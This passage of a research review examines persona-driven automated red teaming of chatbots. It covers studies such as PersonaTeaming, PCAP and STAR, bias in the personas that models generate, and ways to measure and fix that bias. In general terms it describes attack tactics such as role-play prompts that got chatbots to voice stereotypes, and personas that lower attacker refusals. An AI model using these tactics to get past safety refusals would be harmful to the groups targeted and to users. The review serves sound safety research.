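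Participants who edited the persona-generated prompts more had more successful attacks (r = .79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that red teamers should refine prompts instead of drafting more personas. With only 11 participants, the 95% confidence intervals run from .35 to .94 and from −.91 to −.14, so either relationship could be strong or fairly weak. Significant correlations in a sample this small are also likely to be exaggerated, because only those beyond about .60 in either direction reach the usual threshold. Deng and colleagues reported only the statistically significant relationships and treat them as hypotheses.

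Both correlations could also arise even if writing personas and editing were equally effective. Each edit creates another prompt to try. If every attempt had a 30% chance of working, a person who made three attempts would average 0.9 successes and a person who made nine would average 2.7. Writing personas also leaves less of a half-hour session for editing. The participant with the most personas made three edits and had no successes, while another wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Successes per attempt would be a better measure here than total successes.

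The study's most useful finding for realism may be that personas based on the participants themselves made them more reluctant to push towards harmful content. All but one participant wrote such a persona, usually with hobbies and background details. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. Participants gave invented characters skills and manipulative techniques and pushed them further, so the personas with the best claim to represent a real person produced the milder attacks.

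### Whether a red teamer's background changes the attacks

Ganguli and colleagues' anonymous data couldn't show whether people with different backgrounds attack differently, but a later Google DeepMind study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), tested this. In 8,360 conversations, 225 red teamers, all living in the United States, tried to make a chatbot break assigned rules. In some conversations, their task was to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the group made half of these attacks, and outsiders made the other half. Annotators, some from the group and some from outside it, then judged these conversations.

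| Outcome | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamer got the chatbot to break any rule | 41% | 35% | .10 |
| Red teamer got it to break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | .30 |
| Annotator judged that it broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < .01 |
| Annotator judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | .37 |

Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often their attacks succeeded, but this doesn't prove that background makes no difference. The range of differences compatible with the data, calculated from the p-values, runs from a 1-point disadvantage to a 13-point advantage for members on the first measure, and from a 9-point disadvantage to a 3-point advantage on the second.

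The instructions also fixed the rule, the target group, the type of use and how aggressive to be, which left little room for background to matter. Weidinger and colleagues expected members' attacks to resemble those of real malicious users more closely, because members know the common tropes about their own group. But the published results only cover success rates, which don't show whether members used different tactics.

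Background had a clearer effect on the people judging the answers. Members flagged more hate speech than outsiders, and disagreements often involved indirect references to the group or supposedly positive stereotypes. (The paper's text gives combined rates of 45% for members and 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders.) This suggests a weakness in the persona methods described so far, which give an identity to the attacker model but not to the judge. If a persona elicits a subtle insult that only members of a group would recognise, a generic judge may record the attack as a failure.

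In a smaller South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined how red teamers draw on lived experience in their attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities, a group that many Koreans regard as less able than graduates of universities in Seoul. The participants had 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total to elicit such stereotypes from chatbots. They rated 52 of the attempts as successful.

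Many of the scenarios came from participants' own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. They asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a graduate of a regional university for a tutoring job and then disparages the graduate to a friend. Another participant used the same role-play setup for a job interviewer, a member of an online forum and someone going on a blind date.

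Kim and colleagues had given everyone a card of optional templates, and most participants kept it open while they worked. The card included the most common approach by far, which was telling the chatbot to adopt a prejudiced character. So the situations came from participants' experience, but much of the method came from the researchers. Personas may well work in the same way, since details of a person's life change the setting of a prompt more readily than its tactic. The study had no comparison group of people without the experience, so it's impossible to say how many of these scenarios such people would have thought of.

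Red teaming can distress the people who do it, which is one reason testers want a substitute for them. In this study, participants' distress rose sharply during the task, and their view of how others value their group fell. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

### Unequal instructions and unequal effort

Persona-driven attackers are hard to compare with human red teamers because the two rarely do the same task. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Instructions for models typically assign a role, such as expert red teamer, and often add that ethical limits don't apply. Instructions for people usually open with an objective, may suggest topics or strategies, and frequently list things the red teamer must not do. If a model behaves more aggressively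 than a person, the instructions could be the reason.

To test how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues took five sets written for human red teamers and had a model adapt each to nine descriptions of harm. They gave the resulting 45 versions to one attacker model and ran 22,500 attacks on five targets, keeping the attack method and the judge the same. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. They were also higher for very general and very specific descriptions of the harm than for those in between. Adding a persona also makes instructions longer and more specific, so some of its effect on success might come from those changes rather than from the person it describes.

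Human and automated attackers also differ in effort. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on AI defences, points out that an average over human contestants may include many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so it understates how well skilled people do. Counting attempts until the first success can instead make automated attackers look weaker, because they may need far more attempts than a person but spend much less time on each. The fairest summary would probably report success against both the number of attempts and the hours spent, with skilled and unskilled people shown separately.

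### Simulated users are too polite and too helpful

More data exist on ordinary users than on attackers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks with the same AI agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*).

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Its failure rate was 36.4% with people and 22.2% with the most favourable simulators, a reduction of 39%. Missing that many failures would be a serious loss in red teaming, where the tester is trying to find them.

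The simulators made the agent's work easier. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to supply all the relevant details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without comment, while people were more likely to complain.

However, agents succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than they did with humans. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-playing instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate by accident if the effects of its excessive politeness and its confusion cancelled out.

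Asking for more realistic behaviour didn't fix the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona prompt based on what they had learned about real customers. Its messages became more like people's in some ways, but its overall score for similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people. Although the trial covered only one prompt and one model, it suggests that telling an attacker model to be blunt and impatient may make other parts of its behaviour less realistic.

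The people in that study were playing assigned roles, so they may have been more patient than customers with a real refund at stake. Mehri, Laban and colleagues avoided this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) by using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, used a model to infer each user's goal, and gave that goal to 24 simulators. Another model then described how the user behaved in every conversation, real or simulated.

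From those descriptions alone, a simple classifier could tell real users from simulated ones 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real coders. It reproduced the back-and-forth of solving a problem, such as rejecting a proposed solution, but missed terse messages and flat commands, and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. On Mehri and colleagues' distance measure, it was 0.246 from real users on coding and 0.466 on writing, while two matched sets of real users were only 0.028 and 0.020 apart. Part of the gap may be because the simulators all talked to a newer assistant than the WildChat users had.

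The simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the distance was below 0.10, much less than the distance from any of them to real people. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the distance to real people on coding only slightly, to 0.226. Using several attacker models may therefore add less variety than a tester expects, unless the tester chooses models that behave differently.

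These simulators received a goal but no description of a person, so a good persona might have narrowed the gap. Recent benchmarks show that models can stick to a description fairly well. In *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the best model acted in keeping with an assigned trait in 84.7% of tasks, for instance by ordering a vegan meal when its long profile mentioned that it was vegan. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise checks whether a simulated user follows its persona card. But neither benchmark compares the model's behaviour with that of people who fit the description.

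### How much of this applies to attackers

Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond customer service, and none of the users in these two studies was trying to cause harm. But the habits of style probably carry over to simulated attackers, because they appeared in customer service, coding and writing, and across many models, which suggests that they are common to language models in general. PersonaTeaming's prompts have some of the same features. In the published example from the stay-at-home mother, a single sentence contains her role, her worry about her family, the legal obstacle and the request, which is more than most people would say about themselves at once.

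The effect on attack success is much less certain. Helpful simulated customers make the agent's job easier, so tests with them miss failures. In an attack, the same helpfulness might have the opposite effect, because a target may accept a polite request with a ready explanation but refuse the blunt version a real person would type. Persona-based tests would then overestimate the danger from ordinary people.

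On the other hand, real people get annoyed, insist and come back later. An attacker model that politely changes the subject after a refusal would miss any failures that this persistence causes. This could matter because pushing back after a refusal raised some failure rates in SAFE-Teen.

Human attacks also run longer. Kim and colleagues' participants averaged 6.7 exchanges per attack, with a maximum of 26, and conversations in STAR averaged about 16 turns. PersonaTeaming sends single prompts, so its results can't show how a yoga instructor would respond to a refusal, which may be where people differ most.

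Real attackers can also copy other people's methods. One of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the templates and looked up jailbreaking techniques in academic papers. Someone who copies a working prompt from the internet sends text that doesn't reflect their own job, age or way of speaking. A collection of known jailbreaks may represent such attackers more realistically than any persona.

### Records of real misuse

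Attackers' own attempts would provide the most direct evidence about them. WildTeaming (2024) mined attack tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) lists this kind of mining as one way to make automated attacks more diverse. Mined tactics could also supply the independent list that PCAP's comparison of tactics lacked.

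Weidinger and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between red teaming and problems that occurred in real use. They sorted conversations into 20 clusters by meaning, combining STAR's conversations with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers, those from a public contest at the DEF CON security conference, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They observed that no red-teaming set fully overlapped with the flagged conversations. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of the overlap. If p_k is the share of one set that falls in cluster k and q_k is the share of the other, then

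overlap = Σ min(p_k, q_k)

which is 100% for identical distributions and zero for sets with no cluster in common. The overlap with the flagged conversations comes to a little under a third for both Anthropic's crowdworkers and STAR, and about 45% for DEF CON. About 30% of the flagged conversations were requests for advice or recommendations, a cluster that held no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the crowdworkers' conversations and 0.4% of the flagged ones.

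So attacks by people don't closely resemble everyday failures either, and even an attacker model that imitated human red teamers perfectly would produce attacks that differ from those failures in the same way. But the flagged conversations are a poor guide to deliberate misuse. Users flagged them because something had gone wrong, and a person who has just obtained harmful instructions has no reason to complain.

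AI companies see more of this because they can examine the accounts they ban, and they describe some cases in public threat reports. If such a report described people who posed as students or security testers, it would be good evidence that attackers use these false identities, and a sound reason to include them in a test. It would not show how common or effective the identities are, because it would cover only attackers the company noticed.

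The size of the distortion depends on how detection varies with the cover story:

share of records = share of attackers × (detection rate with that story / average detection rate)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers, 300 pose as security testers and 700 give no explanation. The table shows what the company would record if it were better at noticing one group or the other.

| | Attackers | Recorded if posing attracts attention | Recorded if posing avoids it |
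|---|---|---|---|
| Pose as security testers | 300 | 60 (20% noticed) | 15 (5% noticed) |
| Give no explanation | 700 | 35 (5% noticed) | 140 (20% noticed) |
| Share who posed | 30% | 63% | 10% |

The same attackers could thus make posing look like the usual method or a rare one. The second case is more worrying because a good cover story makes a request look innocent to the monitoring system as well as to the model. The most effective false identities may therefore be the least likely to appear in any report. Companies also have no logs from people who download an open-weight model and run it themselves. Random checks of ordinary traffic would give a less distorted picture than a list of banned accounts, but reviewers would still miss attackers who were convincing enough.

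False identities also complicate persona design. A criminal posing as a student may get the vocabulary, deadlines or level of knowledge wrong, whereas a persona that describes a student produces a model's idea of a real student, either honest or ill-intentioned. To imitate the impostor, the persona needs to describe both the person and the role that person is playing. Without being asked for this kind of persona, one practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study created Jake, a spy in Moscow who pretended to teach English at a secondary school. Comparing prompts from "a student" with prompts from "a fraudster posing as a student" would show whether attacker models treat the two differently, without requiring human participants.

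### Matching personas with people of the same description

None of these studies compares persona-based attacks with attempts by people who fit the same descriptions. In their first paper on PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues write that the method is "not designed to realistically emulate" what red teamers with those identities would do, and they suggest involving people where accuracy is crucial.

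Such a comparison would start by recruiting, say, nurses and university students, and giving everyone the same seed prompts, instructions, target and number of attempts. An attacker model would then do the same task with a persona of each kind. Let H_j be the prompts written by people in group j, M_i the prompts written with a persona of group i, and d the average distance between two sets of prompts, in meaning or in tactics. For each persona, the useful quantity is

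match gain = (average of d(M_i, H_j) over the other groups) − d(M_i, H_i)

A positive value means that the persona moves the model's prompts towards those of the intended group. Subtraction removes much of the effect of the model's general habits, because those habits affect its distance from every group. Suppose prompts from a nurse persona are 0.50 from real nurses' prompts and 0.54 from students' prompts. The gain is 0.04, so the persona captures something about how nurses write. But if two random halves of the nurses' own prompts are only 0.20 apart, the persona still writes much less like a nurse than real nurses do. A study that reported only the gain or only the distance could make the method look much better or worse than it is.

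Two more sets of prompts would help explain the result. Prompts written by people outside the group who imitate it would directly test the practitioner's remark about outsiders. Prompts from the attacker model without a persona would show how much the persona reduces the distance.

Deng and colleagues may already have enough data for a small version of this comparison. Their practitioners wrote attacks by hand in the first session, and ten of them later wrote personas of themselves, which the attacker model used to produce more attacks. If personas capture anything about individuals, the attacks generated from a participant's own persona should resemble that participant's handwritten attacks more closely than they resemble other participants'. Ten people and three seed prompts are too few for a firm answer, but the comparison would take very little work.

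Larger studies would have to recruit beyond the existing pool of participants. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts. The STAR participants all lived in the United States, and Mehri and colleagues used only English conversations. There is therefore hardly any human data for checking a persona such as a Moscow historian or a Japanese yoga instructor. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Programmes like this could help to find suitable participants.

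Researchers can recruit nurses, teachers and students, but real fraudsters are unlikely to agree to take part. Volunteers who pretend to be criminals are doing much the same thing as the attacker model. For malicious personas, testers will therefore have to rely on records of misuse, which are incomplete. This means researchers could establish how realistic the everyday personas are, but the expert attackers, which had the higher success rates in PersonaTeaming, are the hardest to check.

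## Audits of the personas: what the generating model puts in and leaves out

Testers can't recruit real fraudsters to compare with a fraudster persona, but they can read a few hundred persona descriptions and count who appears, in which jobs and with which motives. This count can reveal generator bias, meaning the stereotypes, omissions and habits a model brings to the personas and prompts it writes.

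### Where generator bias enters

Bias can enter when a model invents the persona. In PCAP, Morasso and colleagues ask the model for a character with "questionable morality and ethics" and offer a list of literary types that includes villains, sidekicks and tragic heroes. Their published example is Gregory Huffman, a 60-year-old transport manager from Lima who joined a failed coup, smuggled antiquities and secretly funds rebel groups. A software library probably supplied his name and country at random, and the model made him the son of diplomats to explain the mismatch. The coup, the smuggling and the rebels resemble the plot of a thriller set in Latin America.

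Morasso and colleagues draw personas at random, partly "to avoid human bias". Random selection removes the tester's choices but not the model's, and they acknowledge that the method inherits the biases of its models.

PersonaTeaming asks for experts who are good at producing harmful prompts, which selects for usefulness to an attacker. The form for everyday users is geared to Americans, with a field for the state and a choice between Democrat, Republican and independent. Its religion field offers only "None" and "Religious". In the handwritten examples, both experts are men and both everyday users are women. Deng and colleagues found that the model tended to write expert attackers even when they asked for ordinary people. Neither PCAP nor PersonaTeaming samples a population, and their instructions don't tie the number of nurses, pensioners or immigrants to their share of real users or attackers.

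The attacker model then has to imitate the persona's voice and choose an approach. When PersonaTeaming used generated personas of everyday users, the terms that most distinguished its successful prompts from its failures included "craft compelling", "compelling narrative" and "convince". Deng and colleagues suggest that these terms may reflect how everyday users tell stories to a chatbot. The wording could equally be typical of GPT-4o, since few people ask a chatbot to craft a compelling narrative.

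When the generating model refuses to write an attack, that attack is missing from the test. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had models write harmful comments for online discussions to test content filters. In one setting, GPT-4o refused so often without a persona that its comments contained only 152 different words, compared with 2,152 with personas. PersonaTeaming also used GPT-4o as the attacker, so some of its gains may come from fewer refusals rather than better attacks. Counting the attacker's refusals in each condition would settle this.

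Finally, as the STAR results suggested, the judge model can miss harm that only members of a group would recognise.

These biases multiply. For personas of group g, the number of recorded successes is proportional to

p_g × w_g × s_g × j_g

where p_g is the group's share of the personas, w_g the chance that the attacker agrees to write the prompt, s_g the chance that the target gives a harmful answer, and j_g the chance that the judge notices. Suppose group B supplies 20% of the personas and group A the rest, and the target fails 10% of the time with both. If the attacker writes 90% of A's prompts but 60% of B's, and the judge catches 90% of the failures with A but 60% with B, then B accounts for only 10% of the recorded successes. The target would look safer for B than it is.

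### Who appears and who is missing

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a persona to match each one. Each questionnaire had 24 yes-or-no questions and no demographic facts. GPT-4o had filled them in earlier while playing 655 young women and 171 young men. The models had to supply each persona's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, job, politics and location. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model.

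They then changed the answers to give every persona the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour, and generated five more sets. The average score had been 0.85 out of 6, so this was an extreme change. The table gives average shares of the personas.

| Model | Women | White | Black | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism |
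|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 99.0% | 0.05% | 29.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 62.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 99.1% | 0% | 0.02% | 3.0% |

The same questionnaires produced personas that were between 0% and 91% women, depending on the model. Black people made up at most 1% of any model's personas, and none of the original personas was Muslim or Jewish. The average age was between 28 and 32, and most of the personas lived in large American cities.

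The share of non-binary personas also rose with maximum psychoticism, from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking this trait to LGBTQ+ identity, and they warn that the models may be treating a minority identity as a sign of disorder. A milder possibility is that the models interpreted the answers as unconventional rather than hostile, since psychoticism scores also correlate with creativity and most of the models gave these personas more creative jobs. Either way, a tester who asks for an antisocial character could get mostly minority characters without requesting them. This matters for PCAP, which specifies personas with questionable morals, although nobody has measured their demographics.

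All five models are old by now, but Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) found in *When LLMs Imagine People* that larger and newer models were not consistently fairer. They asked twelve models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, to "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" at a time until they had 10,000 distinct personas from each. Some biases declined in one version and returned in a later one.

Their measure, Cramér's V, shows how strongly two characteristics go together:

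V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

Here n is the number of personas, k and r are the numbers of categories in the two characteristics, and χ² measures the gap between the observed counts and those expected if the characteristics were unrelated. For example, a set of 100 personas might contain 50 women, of whom 40 are nurses and 10 are engineers, and 50 men, of whom 10 are nurses and 40 are engineers. If gender and job were unrelated, each of these four groups would have 25 personas, so each count is off by 15. Chi-square is then 4 × 15²/25 = 36, and V is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cao and colleagues calculated V for 16 pairs of characteristics, such as ethnicity and social class, and adjusted it for the number of categories. Some characteristics that looked fair separately showed strong bias in combination.

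Cramér's V can't detect absence, however. The personas from Llama 3.2 3B were all White heterosexual men, so race, gender and sexual orientation never varied and could not correlate with anything. A value of zero isn't realistic either, since most real nurses are women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) avoids both problems by comparing personas from four models with US labour statistics for 41 occupations. A simple summary of such a comparison is

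representation ratio = share of personas / share of the real population

A ratio of 1 means a group appears as often as it should, and 0 means it never appears. The labour statistics include only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, so the ratio can't show whether other groups are missing.

### How results shift as a model writes more

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a model supplies more and more of the description. They generated about a million personas with six open models, using four levels of detail:

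- age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without a language model
- the same facts, plus items such as income and occupation that a model picked from fixed categories
- the above, plus politics, leisure and other details that a model wrote freely
- the census facts, plus a free-form biography by a model

A language model then voted as each persona in simulated US presidential elections. The personas with only census facts came closest to the real results. Each increase in model-written detail moved the simulated electorate to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the biographies and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 simulation. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also moved left, although the models had presumably seen those results in training.

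The experiment separates the effect of writing a persona from the effect of acting as one. The same model voted as all four kinds of persona, so the shift must come from the added text. Li and colleagues also had every model vote as the other models' personas, and the bias persisted. The short descriptions may have had an advantage, though, because a model given only a person's age, sex, race and state can rely on how such people usually vote.

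The shift went beyond politics. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The biographies also became more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while words for hardship were largely missing. One model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

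PCAP adds a free-form life story to random demographic facts, so its personas resemble the most biased kind in this experiment. But its instructions specify dubious characters, and PersonaTeaming's specify "vulnerable populations" among the everyday users, so neither set is likely to be as positive as Li and colleagues' personas. Without such instructions, a model might well omit people in debt, in pain or in trouble, who are some of the users most important to include in a safety test.

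### Whether personas make the writing more varied

A biased set of personas could still produce varied prompts. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested this with ordinary requests. They first compared two sets of prompts that models had written for personas with two sets written by people. The measures were:

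- compression ratio: how much a compression program shrinks the text, since repetitive text shrinks more
- grammar compression: the same ratio for the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech
- sequence variety: how many of the word sequences are unique, added up over several lengths
- self-repetition: how often long phrases recur in different texts
- similarity: how close the texts are in meaning, according to a language model

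The persona-written prompts were less varied on all five measures. Their compression ratios were 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets, and their self-repetition scores were 5.73 and 6.96, against 2.95 and 4.10. This doesn't show that personas reduced variety, because the comparison didn't include prompts that a model had written without personas.

In the second experiment, two models answered 100 creative-writing requests with no persona, with a short one such as "a PR manager", or with a longer one that added the manager's special knowledge. The experiment paired each request with each of 100 personas. In some versions, the models also had to keep their answers about as short as a person's. Higher values mean more variety in the sequence column and less variety in the others.

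| Writer and condition | Compression | Grammar compression | Sequence variety | Self-repetition | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, short persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, long persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no persona, length limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
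| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, long persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no persona, length limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Personas improved all four measures of lexical diversity (variety of wording) for DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, but only the two compression measures for Llama. They did not make either model's answers more varied in meaning. Kambhatla and colleagues concluded that personas raise lexical diversity mainly in larger models, and that adding fine detail to the personas helps little.

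For Llama, a length limit without a persona did better on every measure than a persona without a limit. Text length affects these scores, as it affected Tava's, so the fairest comparison applies the limit both with and without a persona. Under that comparison, the long persona still lowered DeepSeek's compression ratio from 2.29 to 2.20 and Llama's from 2.57 to 2.51, a real but small gain.

Answers written with the short and long versions of a persona had an average cosine similarity of 0.79. Kambhatla and colleagues did not report the similarity between answers from unrelated personas, so it is hard to tell whether 0.79 is high. The similarity tended to be higher when the request was longer, which they take to mean that detailed instructions override the persona. If the same is true of attacks, a persona may have little influence on an attacker that already has a harm, a style and two worked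 examples to follow.

Lee and colleagues found larger gains when models wrote harmful comments. Each persona combined a user profile with a trolling strategy, and the model replied to a real Reddit discussion. For Llama 3.1 70B, the vocabulary grew from 4,044 to 6,776 words, and the entropy of harm types rose from 2.25 to 2.70. The average embedding distance across the whole dataset was 0.920, close to the 0.923 and 0.932 of two human-curated trolling datasets.

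The strategies explain some of this. A model with six assigned strategies will produce more kinds of harm than a model with none, just as PCAP's cards widened the range of tactics. Lee and colleagues also tested the profiles without the strategies, and a plot of the results suggests that profiles alone make the comments more varied. For example, a persona who liked military history compared Korean pop stars' usernames to those of North Korean hackers. The profile changed the subject of the insult. That variety matters for a content filter, but it may be less useful to an attacker who needs a new way past a refusal.

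### Groups described from outside

A persona set can include a group and still portray it badly. The model may flatten the group, making its members seem more alike than they are. It may also portray the group as an outsider would. One of PersonaTeaming's practitioners noticed this problem, and the comparison with real group members in the previous section supports that observation.

Li and colleagues' biographies may show signs of both. The words "cultural" and "heritage" were common in them, but few people would introduce themselves by their heritage when asking a chatbot for help. An attacker model that reads such a biography may write about the group instead of writing as one of its members.

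Amidei and colleagues cite experiments by Lutz and others in which small changes to the prompt's wording, such as how it assigns the role, substantially altered how stereotyped the portrayals were, especially for marginalised groups. They also cite work by Liu and others showing that models are less faithful to a persona whose traits rarely occur together in real people. So a tester who writes a persona that breaks a stereotype can't assume that the attacker model will portray that persona faithfully.

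Testers can measure flattening by having a model write prompts as various members of one group, then comparing the average distance between those prompts with the average distance between prompts by real members. If the first is much smaller, the model has flattened the group. Comparing one persona with one person can't reveal this because it doesn't measure variation within the group.

### What an unrealistic persona can still find

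A defender of persona-based red teaming can reply that what the personas include or leave out doesn't matter if the attack works. If a prompt written for a parrot-owning smuggler persona gets the target model to explain money laundering, the target has a fault, and a real criminal could send the same prompt. This is a good argument, and the developer has to fix the fault in any case.

The argument applies only to the faults that a test finds. When a test finds none, the result depends on which personas it included. If the generating model never writes a Muslim persona, the test may never include the questions on which the target treats Muslims badly, so finding no such failures is not evidence that the target is safe.

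Nor does the argument justify estimates of how often real users will meet a fault. For that, a tester needs each group's share of users, u_g, and its failure rate, f_g:

overall failure rate = Σ u_g × f_g

Suppose 90% of users belong to a group for whom 2% of conversations go wrong, and 10% belong to a group for whom 30% do. The true overall rate is 4.8%. A persona set split equally between the groups would give 16%, and a set that left out the smaller group would give 2%. Reweighting can correct the first error but not the second, because it needs figures for both groups. It also works only if conversations with the personas go wrong as often as conversations with the real people they represent.

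Developers with limited time also use failure rates to decide what to fix first. If a generator writes many dramatic criminals and few tired parents, faults that affect parents may look rarer and less urgent than they are.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Testers can draw the basic facts about a persona from a census. Li and colleagues' results support this, at least for opinions, but they point out two limits. Published census tables often give each characteristic separately, and combining them at random can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. A census also leaves out most of what affects how a person writes. Because there is no census of attackers, the method suits everyday users better than malicious ones.

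Real user data can supply some of what a census lacks. Lee and colleagues based each profile on a Reddit discussion and drew its interests from a list of 30,472 forum names. This gives a model unusual material, but they did not compare the resulting profiles with ones a model invented without Reddit data. They drew the forum names at random, which gives a tiny forum the same chance of selection as a huge one, so the interests don't represent Reddit's users.

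Using several generating models should help if their biases differ. The best direct evidence comes from Core War, a programming game in which short programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) had language models write and revise these programs and stored the best one in each cell of a grid, much as Rainbow Teaming does with prompts. With about the same total number of model calls, a single model filled 63.0% of the cells, four copies of one model filled 59.0%, and four different models filled 80.6%. The gain in coverage therefore came from mixing models rather than from running several searches at once. Donaghy and Rastogi caution that they tested only this game.

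Mixing models can't fill a gap they all share. An equal mix of Amidei and colleagues' five sets would be about 45% women, a large improvement on most of the individual sets, but only 0.2% Black. Similarly, combining two models brought Mehri and colleagues' simulated users only slightly closer to real people.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, aims to cover a wide range of users rather than match a population. It argues that rare users often cause the most serious failures, and that a set of personas in realistic proportions will contain few of them. For each setting, such as a food-delivery service, the system takes two or three characteristics on which people differ, such as budget and diet. It first chooses positions along these scales for the whole set of personas, then writes each description separately. PersonaTeaming and PCAP don't plan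 the whole set, so nothing in them detects which kinds of people are missing.

An automated search rewrote the generator's code over 500 rounds. Each version produced 25 personas per setting, a model answered questionnaires as those personas, and the search kept versions whose answers were more spread out. Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from the best version with 1,000 real people on a personality test that the search had not used.

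| Source of the personas | Share of the human range covered | Share within the human range |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 62.9% | 98% |
| Generator rewritten once by a strong model to increase diversity | 54.1% | 100% |
| Personas based on US demographic statistics | 51.5% | 100% |
| Names only | 28.1% | 100% |

A separate sample of real people covered 91.1% of the range, so the best generator still missed a lot. Personas based on demographic statistics covered only about half, which suggests that matching a population's ages and races doesn't guarantee a representative mix of personalities.

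The evolved personas also found more problems with two imaginary products. With an assistant for people moving to London, they raised 78.9% of the problems that any method found, compared with 73.7% for the generator rewritten once. They noticed, for example, that a deposit might fall due before the first salary arrived. With a meal-delivery service, the figures were 76.9% and 73.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The personas based on US statistics raised 53.5% of the problems on the London test, but they are a poor match for that setting.

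This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but it doesn't come from red teaming. The personas answered questionnaires and reacted to products, and nobody has tested whether they write more varied attacks. A language model also chose the characteristics for the settings used in the search, so the search would not cover any kind of difference the model overlooked.

Realism also needs a better check. Three other models judged 93.0% to 99.2% of 1,000 personas realistic, but no humans rated them. In the meal-delivery test, the personas with only a name scored highest on plausibility, at 4.96 out of 5, but raised only 15.7% of the problems. A tester who kept only the most plausible personas would discard many of the useful ones.

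People from the group a persona depicts could catch stereotypes that a model would accept. STAR gives some reason to expect this, because members of a group flagged more hate speech than outsiders did. But nobody has compared attacks from reviewed and unreviewed personas. Reviewers also see only the personas that the model generated, so they should also receive a list of who is missing.

### A proposed audit

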